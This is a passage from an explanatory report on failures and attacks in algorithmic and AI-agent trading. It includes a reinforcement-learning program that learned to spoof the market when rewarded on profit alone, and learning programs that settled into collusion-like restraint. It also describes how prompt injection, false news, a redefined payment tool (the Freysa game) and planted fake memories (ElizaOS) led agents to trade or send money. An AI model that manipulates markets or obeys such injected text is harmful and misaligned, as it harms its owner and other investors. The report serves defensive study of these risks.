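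A hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion when the error happened. The London desk instead had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, which the bank later cut to $250 million. A limit per stock can't replace one on the total, because 300 orders just below $250 million would still add up to nearly $75 billion. Even the New York limit would have let through a basket fifty times the intended size, at $2.9 billion.

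The people monitoring the trades did little to contain the error. The team that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but, instead of acting on them, called other desks to ask why the market was falling. Software at a second monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

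### Faults between systems

The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. An earlier incident, in May 2018, shows what such tests can miss. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price so that the trades cancelled out.

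An exchange correctly rejected two linked Citigroup orders, a purchase and a matching sale, because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's monitoring software didn't show that the orders belonged together, and staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

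An end-to-end test could expose such faults. The firm would send an absurdly large order through copies of all its systems, with a price feed switched off, and record where it stopped. If the firm uses a learned model, the test should include the model's data feeds, because a model may produce an ordinary-looking forecast from a missing price that another program recorded as −1.

### Feedback in the flash crash

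Programs at different firms can also cause a failure together, even if each follows its instructions. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the official investigation, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

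High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds. In one period of about 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the fund's program tries to sell 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If fast traders resell those contracts to one another and volume rises to 30,000, the program tries to sell 2,700, even though no additional long-term buyer has appeared.

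The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account that traded the contract and found that the high-frequency traders and other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. They could therefore absorb only a small part of the sale. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before, which suggests that their programs hadn't malfunctioned.

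The fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, but used a program that also took account of price and time, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. Prosecutors later alleged that a London trader's deceptive orders had contributed to the crash, but this kind of feedback can occur without deception.

### When many firms use similar models

Herding occurs when many traders make the same decision at once. It can happen even if their programs don't react to one another, because similar models trained on similar data can reach the same conclusion.

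Suppose each of *N* firms places orders that vary around zero with standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between any two firms' orders is *c*. The standard deviation of their combined orders is

*s* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*).

Suppose 100 firms trade the same asset, and each firm's net order has a standard deviation of *s*. If the firms trade independently, their combined net order has a standard deviation of 10*s*, because most purchases and sales cancel out. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of firms raises it to 33*s*, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 71*s*. Each firm's own risk is unchanged, so a firm that tests only its own model won't find the problem.

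In August 2007, before today's AI models, several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, which moved prices against the others and led them to sell too. Risk limits can add to such selling if they force many firms to reduce their positions after the same loss.

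It is unclear whether AI has made trading more uniform. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists correlations between markets among the AI risks that are hardest to monitor, because data are limited and firms' use of AI isn't transparent, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). *AI and Financial Stability* (Oezcan, 2025), a presentation from the board's secretariat, describes the growth in AI use as "not yet transformational" but says it could amplify existing weaknesses. Regulators could learn more by asking firms which models and data suppliers they share, and by running the same market scenario through several firms' models.

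### Trading programs that learn not to compete

When two traders know that an asset is underpriced, both want to buy it, but their purchases raise the price. They would earn more in total if both bought less, although each could gain by buying more while the other held back. Traders in a cartel solve this problem by agreeing to limit their purchases. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs could reach a similar outcome without communicating.

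In the main simulation, two programs trade a new asset in each round. Each program receives only the asset's true value and the previous round's price and value, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. Other simulated investors either trade at random or respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price based on the total of the programs' and random traders' orders.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, called *Q*, for every order size in every situation. After a trade, it updates one entry:

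new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + ρ × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here α, set at 0.01, controls how fast new results replace old ones, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. At first the programs often choose at random, and later they mostly choose the order with the highest *Q*. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and ended a session only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

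They measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the programs' average profit, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit of a perfect cartel. Competition therefore scores 0 and a cartel scores 1. The average was between 0 and 1 at every level of random trading that the researchers tried, and was highest when there was either very little random trading or a great deal.

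The reasons differ at the two extremes. When there is little random trading, the price reveals whether someone has traded aggressively. The programs learn to place small orders after a moderate price movement and large ones after a sharp one. A program that breaks the pattern for a quick profit therefore faces a round of fierce competition, much like the punishment that holds a human cartel together.

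When much of the trading in a market is random, the programs hold back because of a learning error. If a large order does badly by chance, the program lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops trying it, so the estimate stays too low. If the order does well by chance, the program repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Chance affects the profit on large orders more, so the programs abandon too many of them. Both programs then trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

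Under both mechanisms, stronger collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so a given order moved the price more. Collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. This is a fair criticism of the word, especially for the second mechanism, which is closer to a shared mistake, but it doesn't change the effect on other investors. A more serious doubt is whether the simulation resembles a real market, where traders rarely know an asset's exact value and conditions don't stay the same for 20 million rounds. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, which makes long training feasible. But the programs would then trade against rivals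 that had trained differently. The experiments show that this kind of collusion is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

### Kill switches and circuit breakers

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone on an exchange after a large price movement. Both act after trading has begun, whereas a pre-trade limit can stop a wrong order before it reaches the market.

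| Case | Pre-trade limit | Kill switch | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A connected limit on exposure would have stopped it almost at once | Early use would have prevented most of the loss | Could have paused some stocks, but not the faulty router |
| Citigroup | A $4bn limit on the basket would have stopped it entirely | Faster use would have reduced the sales | Could have paused some stocks after their prices had fallen |
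| Flash crash | A price limit on the fund's program would have slowed its sales | Could have stopped the fund's program, but not the other selling | Helped in futures, but failed to protect many shares |
| Herding | Limits each firm's exposure, but may make many firms sell together | Stops one firm only | Gives other buyers time to arrive |
| Learned collusion | Little help, because each order looks normal | Little help, because nobody sees a fault | No help, because prices needn't move sharply |

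A kill switch has to work separately from the program it stops, and staff must be allowed to use it before they understand the fault. Knight's engineers spent the 45 minutes looking for a cause. At Citigroup, the trader noticed something wrong at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the orders and didn't succeed until 9:10:30. At the average pace of the sales, about $350 million of shares sold in those three and a half minutes. A kill switch can limit a loss but not reverse it, because trades already made still stand.

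The flash crash is the best evidence for circuit breakers. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange reopened with an auction. The price then stabilised and began to recover.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some individual shares, but brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges, where prices kept falling. One share in the consulting firm Accenture sold for $0.01, according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. More than 300 securities traded at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. US regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares that apply on every exchange. Trading across the whole US share market also pauses when the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and ends for the day if it falls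 by 20%. Knight's error probably wouldn't have triggered a market-wide pause, because its purchases and sales nearly balanced.

Automatic stops require the same choice of threshold as fraud detectors. Citigroup's system used to suspend an order when the stock's price had moved by 5%. The bank raised this to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic caused large price movements, and didn't review it again until after the 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that the old setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. A temporary change to such a limit should therefore have an expiry date, so that the old value returns unless someone renews the change.

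## How can trading systems be deceived?

The failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup involved no attacker, but outsiders can also cause a trading program to place bad orders. Trading programs read public orders, prices and news, and anyone with a brokerage or social media account can add to this information.

### Fake orders in the order book

An exchange lists the unfilled orders for each share in an order book, which shows how many shares traders want to buy or sell at each price. When buyers want far more shares than sellers offer, the price is more likely to rise. Many trading programs therefore calculate the imbalance

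(*V*_b − *V*_a) / (*V*_b + *V*_a),

where *V*_b is the number of shares wanted at the best buying price and *V*_a the number offered at the best selling price. The result is close to 1 when nearly all the orders are to buy and close to −1 when nearly all are to sell.

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which large orders on one side of the book trigger trades on the other. Suppose the book holds 1,000 shares on each side, so the imbalance is 0. A trader who wants to sell adds fake buy orders for 3,000 shares, which raises the imbalance to 0.6. A program that treats these as real demand buys shares and pushes up the price. The trader then sells to the program and cancels the fake orders.

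The spoofer's main risk is that someone accepts the fake orders before they can be cancelled. According to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), spoofers are therefore more likely to place them away from the best price. A program that reads ten price levels would count such orders, while one that reads only the best price would miss them. The United States banned spoofing in 2010, but honest traders also cancel many orders, so a regulator has to show what the trader intended.

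### Attacks on price forecasts

Spoofers used to design their fake orders by hand. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether an optimisation program could find smaller and more effective ones. Their target models read one minute of order-book data and forecast whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. At each moment, the input was the average price of all orders at the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by size:

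Σ(price × size) / Σ(size).

An attacker can move the average price of buy and sell orders, weighted by number of shares, without changing the price of any order. If traders want to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and offer 1,000 at $9.02, the average is $9.010. An attacker who offers another 1,000 at $9.02 raises it to $9.013.

The attacker could add orders at those twenty prices but couldn't alter anyone else's. On Ford shares, a neural network was right 36.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The attack cut the network's accuracy to 7.2% with added orders worth about $24,000, which made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Across all models and stocks, the attacker needed between $5,000 and $54,000 of capital but lost less than $1 on average, before fees. Random orders worth over $2 million reduced accuracy much less.

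That attacker knew the model and could see the whole minute in advance, which is impossible in a live market. In a more realistic test, the researchers calculated one fixed sequence of orders from old data and used it on later data, including against models they hadn't used to design it. The sequence turned between 10% and 40% of the correct forecasts it targeted into the forecast the attacker wanted. Attacks on Nvidia mostly failed even when the attacker had full knowledge. Its shares cost about twenty times as much as Ford's and traded less, so an attacker could change the average only in large steps.

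Goldblum and colleagues replayed recorded data, so other traders couldn't react to the fake orders. Their models were only slightly better than guessing, and they didn't measure whether an attacker would make money. The study shows that a program can rediscover spoofing and do it with small orders, but not that a real trading firm would lose money to it.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who controls the price data, such as a dishonest broker or a hacker who intercepts the data on its way to the trader. The models they attacked used 25 minutes of prices to forecast whether the price would rise or fall over the next five, with an accuracy of 66% to 68%. The researchers used three days of old data to calculate a single pattern of small changes, which they added to prices from the following six weeks. The pattern altered prices by only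 0.02% to 0.03%, or less than four cents on an average $141 share, but the models then forecast a rise more than 92% of the time. The price did rise in half of the test cases, so the attack had to change only some of the forecasts.

Defences that help fraud detectors worked poorly here. One detector failed to find the altered data and another raised too many false alarms, even though the researchers had trained both on the exact pattern to look for. With adversarial training, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time, while accuracy on genuine prices fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. The real patterns in prices are probably about as faint as the attacker's changes, so a model that learns to ignore the changes also misses the real patterns.

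Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing prices from several brokers, but a trader has to pay for each feed and tolerate small differences in timing. This check wouldn't stop spoofing, because the fake orders are in the exchange's own book and every broker would report them.

*Targeted Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that change the trend of a 20-day share forecast and get past a neural network trained to recognise altered data. A trading program can also learn to manipulate the market. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) rewarded a program only for profit in a simulated market, and it learned that spoofing was its best strategy. When Byrd reduced the reward for behaviour that resembled spoofing, the program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), another program found manipulative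 strategies in a simulation where a trade's effect on the price wasn't proportional to its size. A firm that trains a program on profit alone should therefore check the program's orders for manipulation, even if nobody at the firm intended any.

### The false tweet of April 2013

False news can move prices more than false orders do. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted, "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value over the next three minutes. Prices recovered soon after the agency denied the report.

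The attackers in 2013 needed a trusted account. An AI agent that trades on news may read unverified posts from many sources, so attackers might not need a trusted account to deceive it. Brokers such as Robinhood already let customers connect agents to their accounts.

Some attacks use text that looks normal to a person but that software reads differently. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment that altered a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. The trading system's annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. A firm can counter many of these tricks by replacing look-alike letters and deleting hidden text before the agent reads the news, but this doesn't protect against false claims written in ordinary text.

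### An attacker who can only post

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena measured the effectiveness of information injection, an attack that feeds ordinary false sentences to a trading agent. Their attacker can post text that reaches the agent's news feed but can't see the agent's instructions, change its code or make trades. The agent consists of about 130 lines of Python code and one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It uses a stock's prices, technical indicators and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

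The researchers wrote 62 short false items, or templates. They designed 25 to compare five techniques and 37 to imitate particular events, such as a takeover or a failed drug approval. The two main experiments used 47 of the templates on 15 US stocks. Across these experiments and some smaller tests, the agents made about 10,000 decisions. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it did without the false item.

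| What the attacker adds | Success rate |
|---|---|
| *False information* | |
| A specific false fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim that opinion has turned | 51% |
| *False instructions (prompt injection)* | |
| An order from a supposed authority | 23% |
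| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 17% |
| An attempt to get around the agent's rules | 9% |
| An attempt to misuse its tools | 7% |

On average, false information succeeded 62% of the time and prompt injection 14%. The agent had no tools to misuse, so it is fairer to leave out the last row, which raises the average for prompt injection to 16%.

Random variation doesn't explain the difference. Wang and Saxena repeated the decision for each stock ten times without an attack, and none of the 150 decisions changed. But they didn't run the same check with a harmless extra news item, so part of the effect could come from adding any text at all.

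Two templates of about 30 words changed the trading decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. In a smaller test, the arrest report's success rate fell to 0% when the researchers removed either its source ("federal investigators") or its urgency cue (such as "BREAKING"), although the claim was the same. The phrase "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success by 60% to 80%. This test used each template on only one stock, with five repetitions per wording, so the fall to 0% is less certain than the 100% success rate across 15 stocks.

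Invented indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held and 12% when it was about to buy, because real indicators already supported the purchase. False facts worked in both situations. The average success rate for all false information ranged from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon, a wider spread than between the five techniques.

The agent checked which company a story was about. Reports that named a different company succeeded only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each target. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed made no difference to the strongest attacks. But those headlines covered general market news, and none contradicted the false report, whereas real coverage might.

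### Why false evidence works better than false instructions

A trading agent has a fixed task, such as following price trends and reacting to important news. An attacker's instruction to ignore that task conflicts with it, and the model often continues the task anyway. A false report that a company's chief executive has been arrested creates no such conflict, because selling would be reasonable if the report were true. The agent can therefore follow its instructions correctly and still make the trade the attacker wants.

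Text filters offer limited protection against false news. A false report of an arrest contains no planted command for a filter to detect, and its wording can be identical to that of a true report. A filter that blocked named sources and urgent language would stop many false reports, but it would also hide genuine breaking news from the agent.

The 14% figure comes from fixed payloads used against an agent without tools, so it doesn't mean that trading agents are safe from prompt injection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review Wang and Saxena (2026) had published a month earlier, reports that more sophisticated injections succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro in tests that didn't involve trading.

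### Larger models, debates and hierarchies

Wang and Saxena evaluated the defences a firm might try first. They ran the strongest attacks on larger models, and separately tested teams of agents that all used the same final trading instructions.

| System | All attacks tested | False facts only |
|---|---|---|
| *Larger models, five stocks* | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% |
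| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% |
| *Teams of agents, eight stocks* | | |
| One agent | 75% | 100% |
| Three analysts who debate | 74% | 100% |
| A chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader | 28% | 12% |
| Three analysts who report to an aggregator | 9% | 12% |

GPT-4o rejected the invented indicators because they contradicted the real ones it had received. It usually accepted an arrest report, which it had nothing to check against. The arrest report did not change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks it had not planned to trade, but often led it to reverse its decision on the other three.

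In the debate, three analysts all read the same false report, and two rounds of discussion turned it into an apparent consensus. In the most successful design, analysts of company finances, price patterns and market mood each wrote an assessment, and an aggregator combined them for the trader. The false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output every time, but the aggregator's summary was cautious enough that the trader usually didn't act.

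It isn't clear that this design can distinguish false news from true. The ordinary news in the test led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks, so the researchers couldn't check whether the aggregator would also weaken the response to a genuine report of an arrest. It probably would, since all three analysts read the same feed and none could verify the story. A fair test would include real breaking news and count how often each design failed to act on it.

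### How much of this applies to real trading

A professional firm would presumably use a better model than GPT-4o-mini, which is old and cheap, but newer models were also deceived. In most of their tests, Wang and Saxena labelled the false item as adversarial, which should have made it easier to reject. When they presented 12 strong templates as ordinary headlines, the attacks succeeded between 46% and 72% of the time on four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The success rate against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0% with the label to 46% without it, so a test that labels its attacks can make a cautious model look much safer than it is.

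The definition of success is broad, counting a cancelled purchase as well as a sale, and a changed quantity as well as a changed action. Changes in quantity alone made up only 5% of the successes. In the event-based templates, 87% of the successful attacks produced exactly the action the attacker wanted, so most weren't random mistakes.

The experiments also didn't move a real market. In a two-month test on recorded prices, each false report that prompted a purchase made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. Repeated false good news left its account with $1,309 more on average than it would have had without the attack, mainly because one of the six stocks happened to rise sharply. Repeated false bad news cost it $309. The attacker controlled the trades but not their results, and would need money and a brokerage account to profit from them.

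Other studies found smaller effects with subtler or broader manipulation. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a program that made small changes to real Bitcoin news and learned from the agent's reactions. The program changed 27% of decisions, even though the attacker could also alter part of the agent's instructions. The edited stories had to stay close to the originals, which may explain why they had less effect than an invented arrest.

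*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured one-month returns on about 100 US stocks, starting with $5,000 and ignoring trading fees. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news. When the researchers replaced some of the news with coordinated false stories, the agent earned 5.26%, less than it earned without news.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% when given the false news. It invested only 27% of its money on average, and its largest holding in one stock was 19%, compared with 77% for the first agent. Yan and colleagues compare its result with the first agent's result without the false news, so it's unclear how much the attack reduced the second agent's return. But smaller positions limit the loss from a false story whether or not the agent treats the story as true.

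### Fifteen designs without a full news check

In their earlier review, Wang and Saxena looked for protections in 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers described an agent that both recorded where a news item came from and required a second source before acting. Seven designs had published code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. One paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss that were missing from its code.

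These are research prototypes, and none of the seven code releases could send an order to a broker. A company that uses one may add its own checks. But the most popular design has over 100,000 stars on the software site GitHub, and a small developer could easily connect it to a brokerage account without adding any checks.

The review also tested three newer models, each managing 300 shares. After an unsourced headline about an investigation by the US securities regulator, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6-luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. A similar headline had succeeded only 29% of the time in the October study, probably because the agent in that study usually had no shares to sell.

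Wang and Saxena then showed the models hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time they saw a copy of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek sold on the fake 2013 Associated Press tweet 99% of the time and Gemini 96%, but GPT-5.6-luna usually held and replied that the report needed confirmation. In this test, the tweet said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often identified the hoax. It had evidently learned about that hoax, which wouldn't help it recognize a new one.

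The review includes a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made decisions at the rates measured for these models. With 400 agents, the false headline about an investigation always caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%. When each agent instead had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The simulation supports the concern about herding, but it can't show how many agents it would take to move a real stock.

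### The cost of waiting for confirmation

In the simulation, the headline had no effect if agents waited for a second source. When this check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The second source has to be independent, like the callback that would have helped at Fideuram, because another outlet may repeat the first report and one post can claim several sources.

Checking who published a report isn't enough to catch a hoax. The hoaxes in the review came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so they would probably all have passed a check on the source's name. A digital signature has the same limitation, because it proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. For some events, an agent can look for an official document, such as a company's filing with the US securities regulator, but real news often breaks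 before any filing exists.

Waiting has a cost because a true report may move the price before the agent acts. Let *q* be the probability that a report is false, *C* the cost of waiting if it is true, and *L* the loss from acting if it is false. As with the threshold for refusing a payment, waiting is cheaper when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of shares and reads a report that may be false. Waiting to sell would cost it $400 if the report were true. If it sold on a false report and bought the shares back, it might lose $100. It should wait only if the report is more than 80% likely to be false. But if hundreds of other agents sell at once and the price drops by 9%, as in one run of the simulation, the loss could be $900. Waiting then makes sense once the report is more than about 31% likely to be false. An owner should therefore make an agent more willing to wait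 when many others are likely to react to the same post.

How much an agent loses by waiting to check a post also depends on its speed. The most popular academic design took over four minutes per decision in Wang and Saxena's test, longer than the market's whole fall after the 2013 tweet. Such an agent would lose little by taking another minute to check a second source. A firm that trades within a fraction of a second has no time to check, and may do better keeping unverified posts out of its system.

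A compromise is to limit what an agent can do before a report is confirmed. If it can sell only a tenth of its shares on an unconfirmed report, a false report does a tenth of the damage, and a true one still lets the agent reduce its risk slightly. The software around the model has to enforce this as a hard limit, because a model that treats the report as true will have a good reason to sell everything.

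The effect of a loss limit also depends on what it makes an agent do. In the simulated market, rules that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss kept the agents from making other price falls worse. Rules that sold the agent's shares at the same point turned 400 of 450 shocks into a price fall of more than half, because each round of sales triggered the next. Exchange pauses didn't help with the false headline, as they never started in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents because the price fell over several minutes instead of all at once.

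Firms also need records to find out which post caused a bad trade. The studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* control what information was available on each date, but only one of the systems logs the path from evidence to trade. A log of every item the agent read, with its source and time, would let the firm trace the false post and block the account that published it.

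## What can go wrong when an AI agent can pay, trade or unlock doors?

An AI agent can make a payment itself, whereas a fraud model only scores the payment and separate software acts on the score. The agent's owner gives it access to a wallet, a brokerage account or the devices in a house, and it reads emails, web pages and messages that anyone may have written. False news can lead the agent into a bad trade, but an attacker who gets it to follow new instructions may be able to take the money directly.

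### Acting with the owner's permissions

When a customer tells a banking app to send £50, the bank can treat the login as evidence that the customer wants the payment. That inference fails with an agent, because the owner supplied the login but the instruction may have come from a stranger's email. The bank receives a valid request from an authorised account and has no obvious reason to refuse it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with special permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

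Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model still takes in both together. Developers can label a stranger's email as data and train the model not to follow instructions in text with that label, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. Researchers broadly agree that prompt injection has no reliable fix, according to *Attacks on Gemini*, an article by the security company Kaspersky.

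*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives results from a large public competition to attack AI agents. Three common strategies each succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, with about 9,000 to 57,000 attempts per strategy. One of them added a fake conversation in which the user had already approved the action. As with repeated attempts at a liveness check, an attacker can easily send more emails to improve the odds. At a 3.7% success rate, 20 independent emails would succeed at least once about 53% of the time.

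### Trading agents for 29 million customers

According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), the US broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026. The customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and tells it in plain English what to do, for example to buy $200 of Ford shares. The agent can also check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight.

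Robinhood gives the agent a dedicated account, lets the customer limit how much it can trade at a time, and offers an option to approve each trade. The dedicated account is probably the most useful protection, because it keeps the rest of the customer's savings out of reach. A limit on each trade doesn't cap the total, so an agent with a $500 limit can still make 40 bad trades worth $20,000. Citigroup's limit per stock similarly couldn't contain an oversized basket of stocks. Requiring approval for each trade conflicts with the overnight strategies, because customers can't approve trades while they're asleep.

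An agent that can only trade is harder to steal from than one that can send money. An attacker would have to profit indirectly, for example by owning a rarely traded stock and getting many agents to buy it.

Over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through a more technical tool that Robinhood released in May. By late September, agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If those accounts made all of them, each averaged about 200 a day, far more than most people would check carefully. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. In July, US lawmakers questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission about the safety of such trading, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), and it is still unclear who would be liable if an agent's trades went wrong.

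### Freysa and the wrong meaning of a tool

Freysa was a public game in which players tried to talk an AI agent into giving away prize money. Its developers launched it on 22 November 2024 and told the agent never to release the prize. The agent had one tool to approve a transfer and another to reject it. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the fees rose as the game went on. Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that the agent's instructions and source code were public, so players could see how it worked.

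After 482 messages from 195 players, one player won about $47,000 from the Freysa AI agent, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). Willison puts the prize at about $45,000. The winner imitated a notice from an administrator, redefined the approval tool as one for accepting incoming money, and then offered to donate $100. The model used the tool to accept the donation, and the software paid out the whole prize.

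The model could release the money while trying to follow its rule against doing so, because the player had misled it about what the tool did. The rule and the tool's description were both text for the model to interpret, but the tool's effect was fixed in code, which transferred the money without checking whether any donation had arrived.

Only one of the 482 messages (0.2%) worked, but it won all the money. By the end, sending a message cost $444.36, which was worthwhile if it had about a 1% chance of winning. The payout ended the game, and there was little to repair because the developers had built the agent to be attacked. A newer model might well refuse the winning message, but a company with a real treasury shouldn't rely on that when ordinary code can block transfers to unknown recipients.

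### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

Many agents save past conversations to refer to later. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested whether an attacker could use these records to steal from users of ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents that trade and send cryptocurrency. Bots built with it managed over $25 million in total at the time. ElizaOS hides a wallet's secret keys from the language model, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing them. However, the model controls when the wallet sends money, so an attacker could still steal by tricking it into making a transfer.

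In the first test, the researchers connected an agent to a wallet and to the social network X, then posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ether, worth a few dollars, to their address. The agent did so, first on a test network and then with real money. The researchers stopped this attack by marking text from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to obey it. But when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, no defence of this kind blocked the malicious request, because the earlier transfer made the new one look normal.

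In the next test, the attacker sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that contained a fake conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the entire message. Later, when a different user on X asked the agent to send cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network.

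ElizaOS was vulnerable because it kept one history for all users and services, and the model could not reliably tell a real past exchange from one that somebody had typed into a message. The researchers also redirected a transfer on another test network by writing a false instruction directly into an agent's database, though a real attacker would first have to break into that database.

The researchers then tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with over 500 attacks on simulated cryptocurrency tasks. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, a strong model in early 2025, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model in the test. The false memory was already in place when these tests began, so the figure doesn't account for the difficulty of planting it.

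Retraining worked much better than written warnings. After training on about 2,200 cryptocurrency requests with false memories and 3,000 ordinary requests, a small open model followed the planted memories in 1.7% of attacks, down from 85.1%. The test covered only 31 simple tasks, and the model had practised on the same kind of attack, a limitation that also applies to adversarial training for fraud detectors. Patlan and colleagues also call for keeping memories separate and checking that nobody has altered them. For payments, a simpler check in ordinary code might catch many of these attacks by refusing to pay any address that differs from the one in the user's current request.

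Poisoned memory remains a problem for newer agents. It was among the methods four research teams used to break AI agents within ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

### The calendar invitation that opened windows

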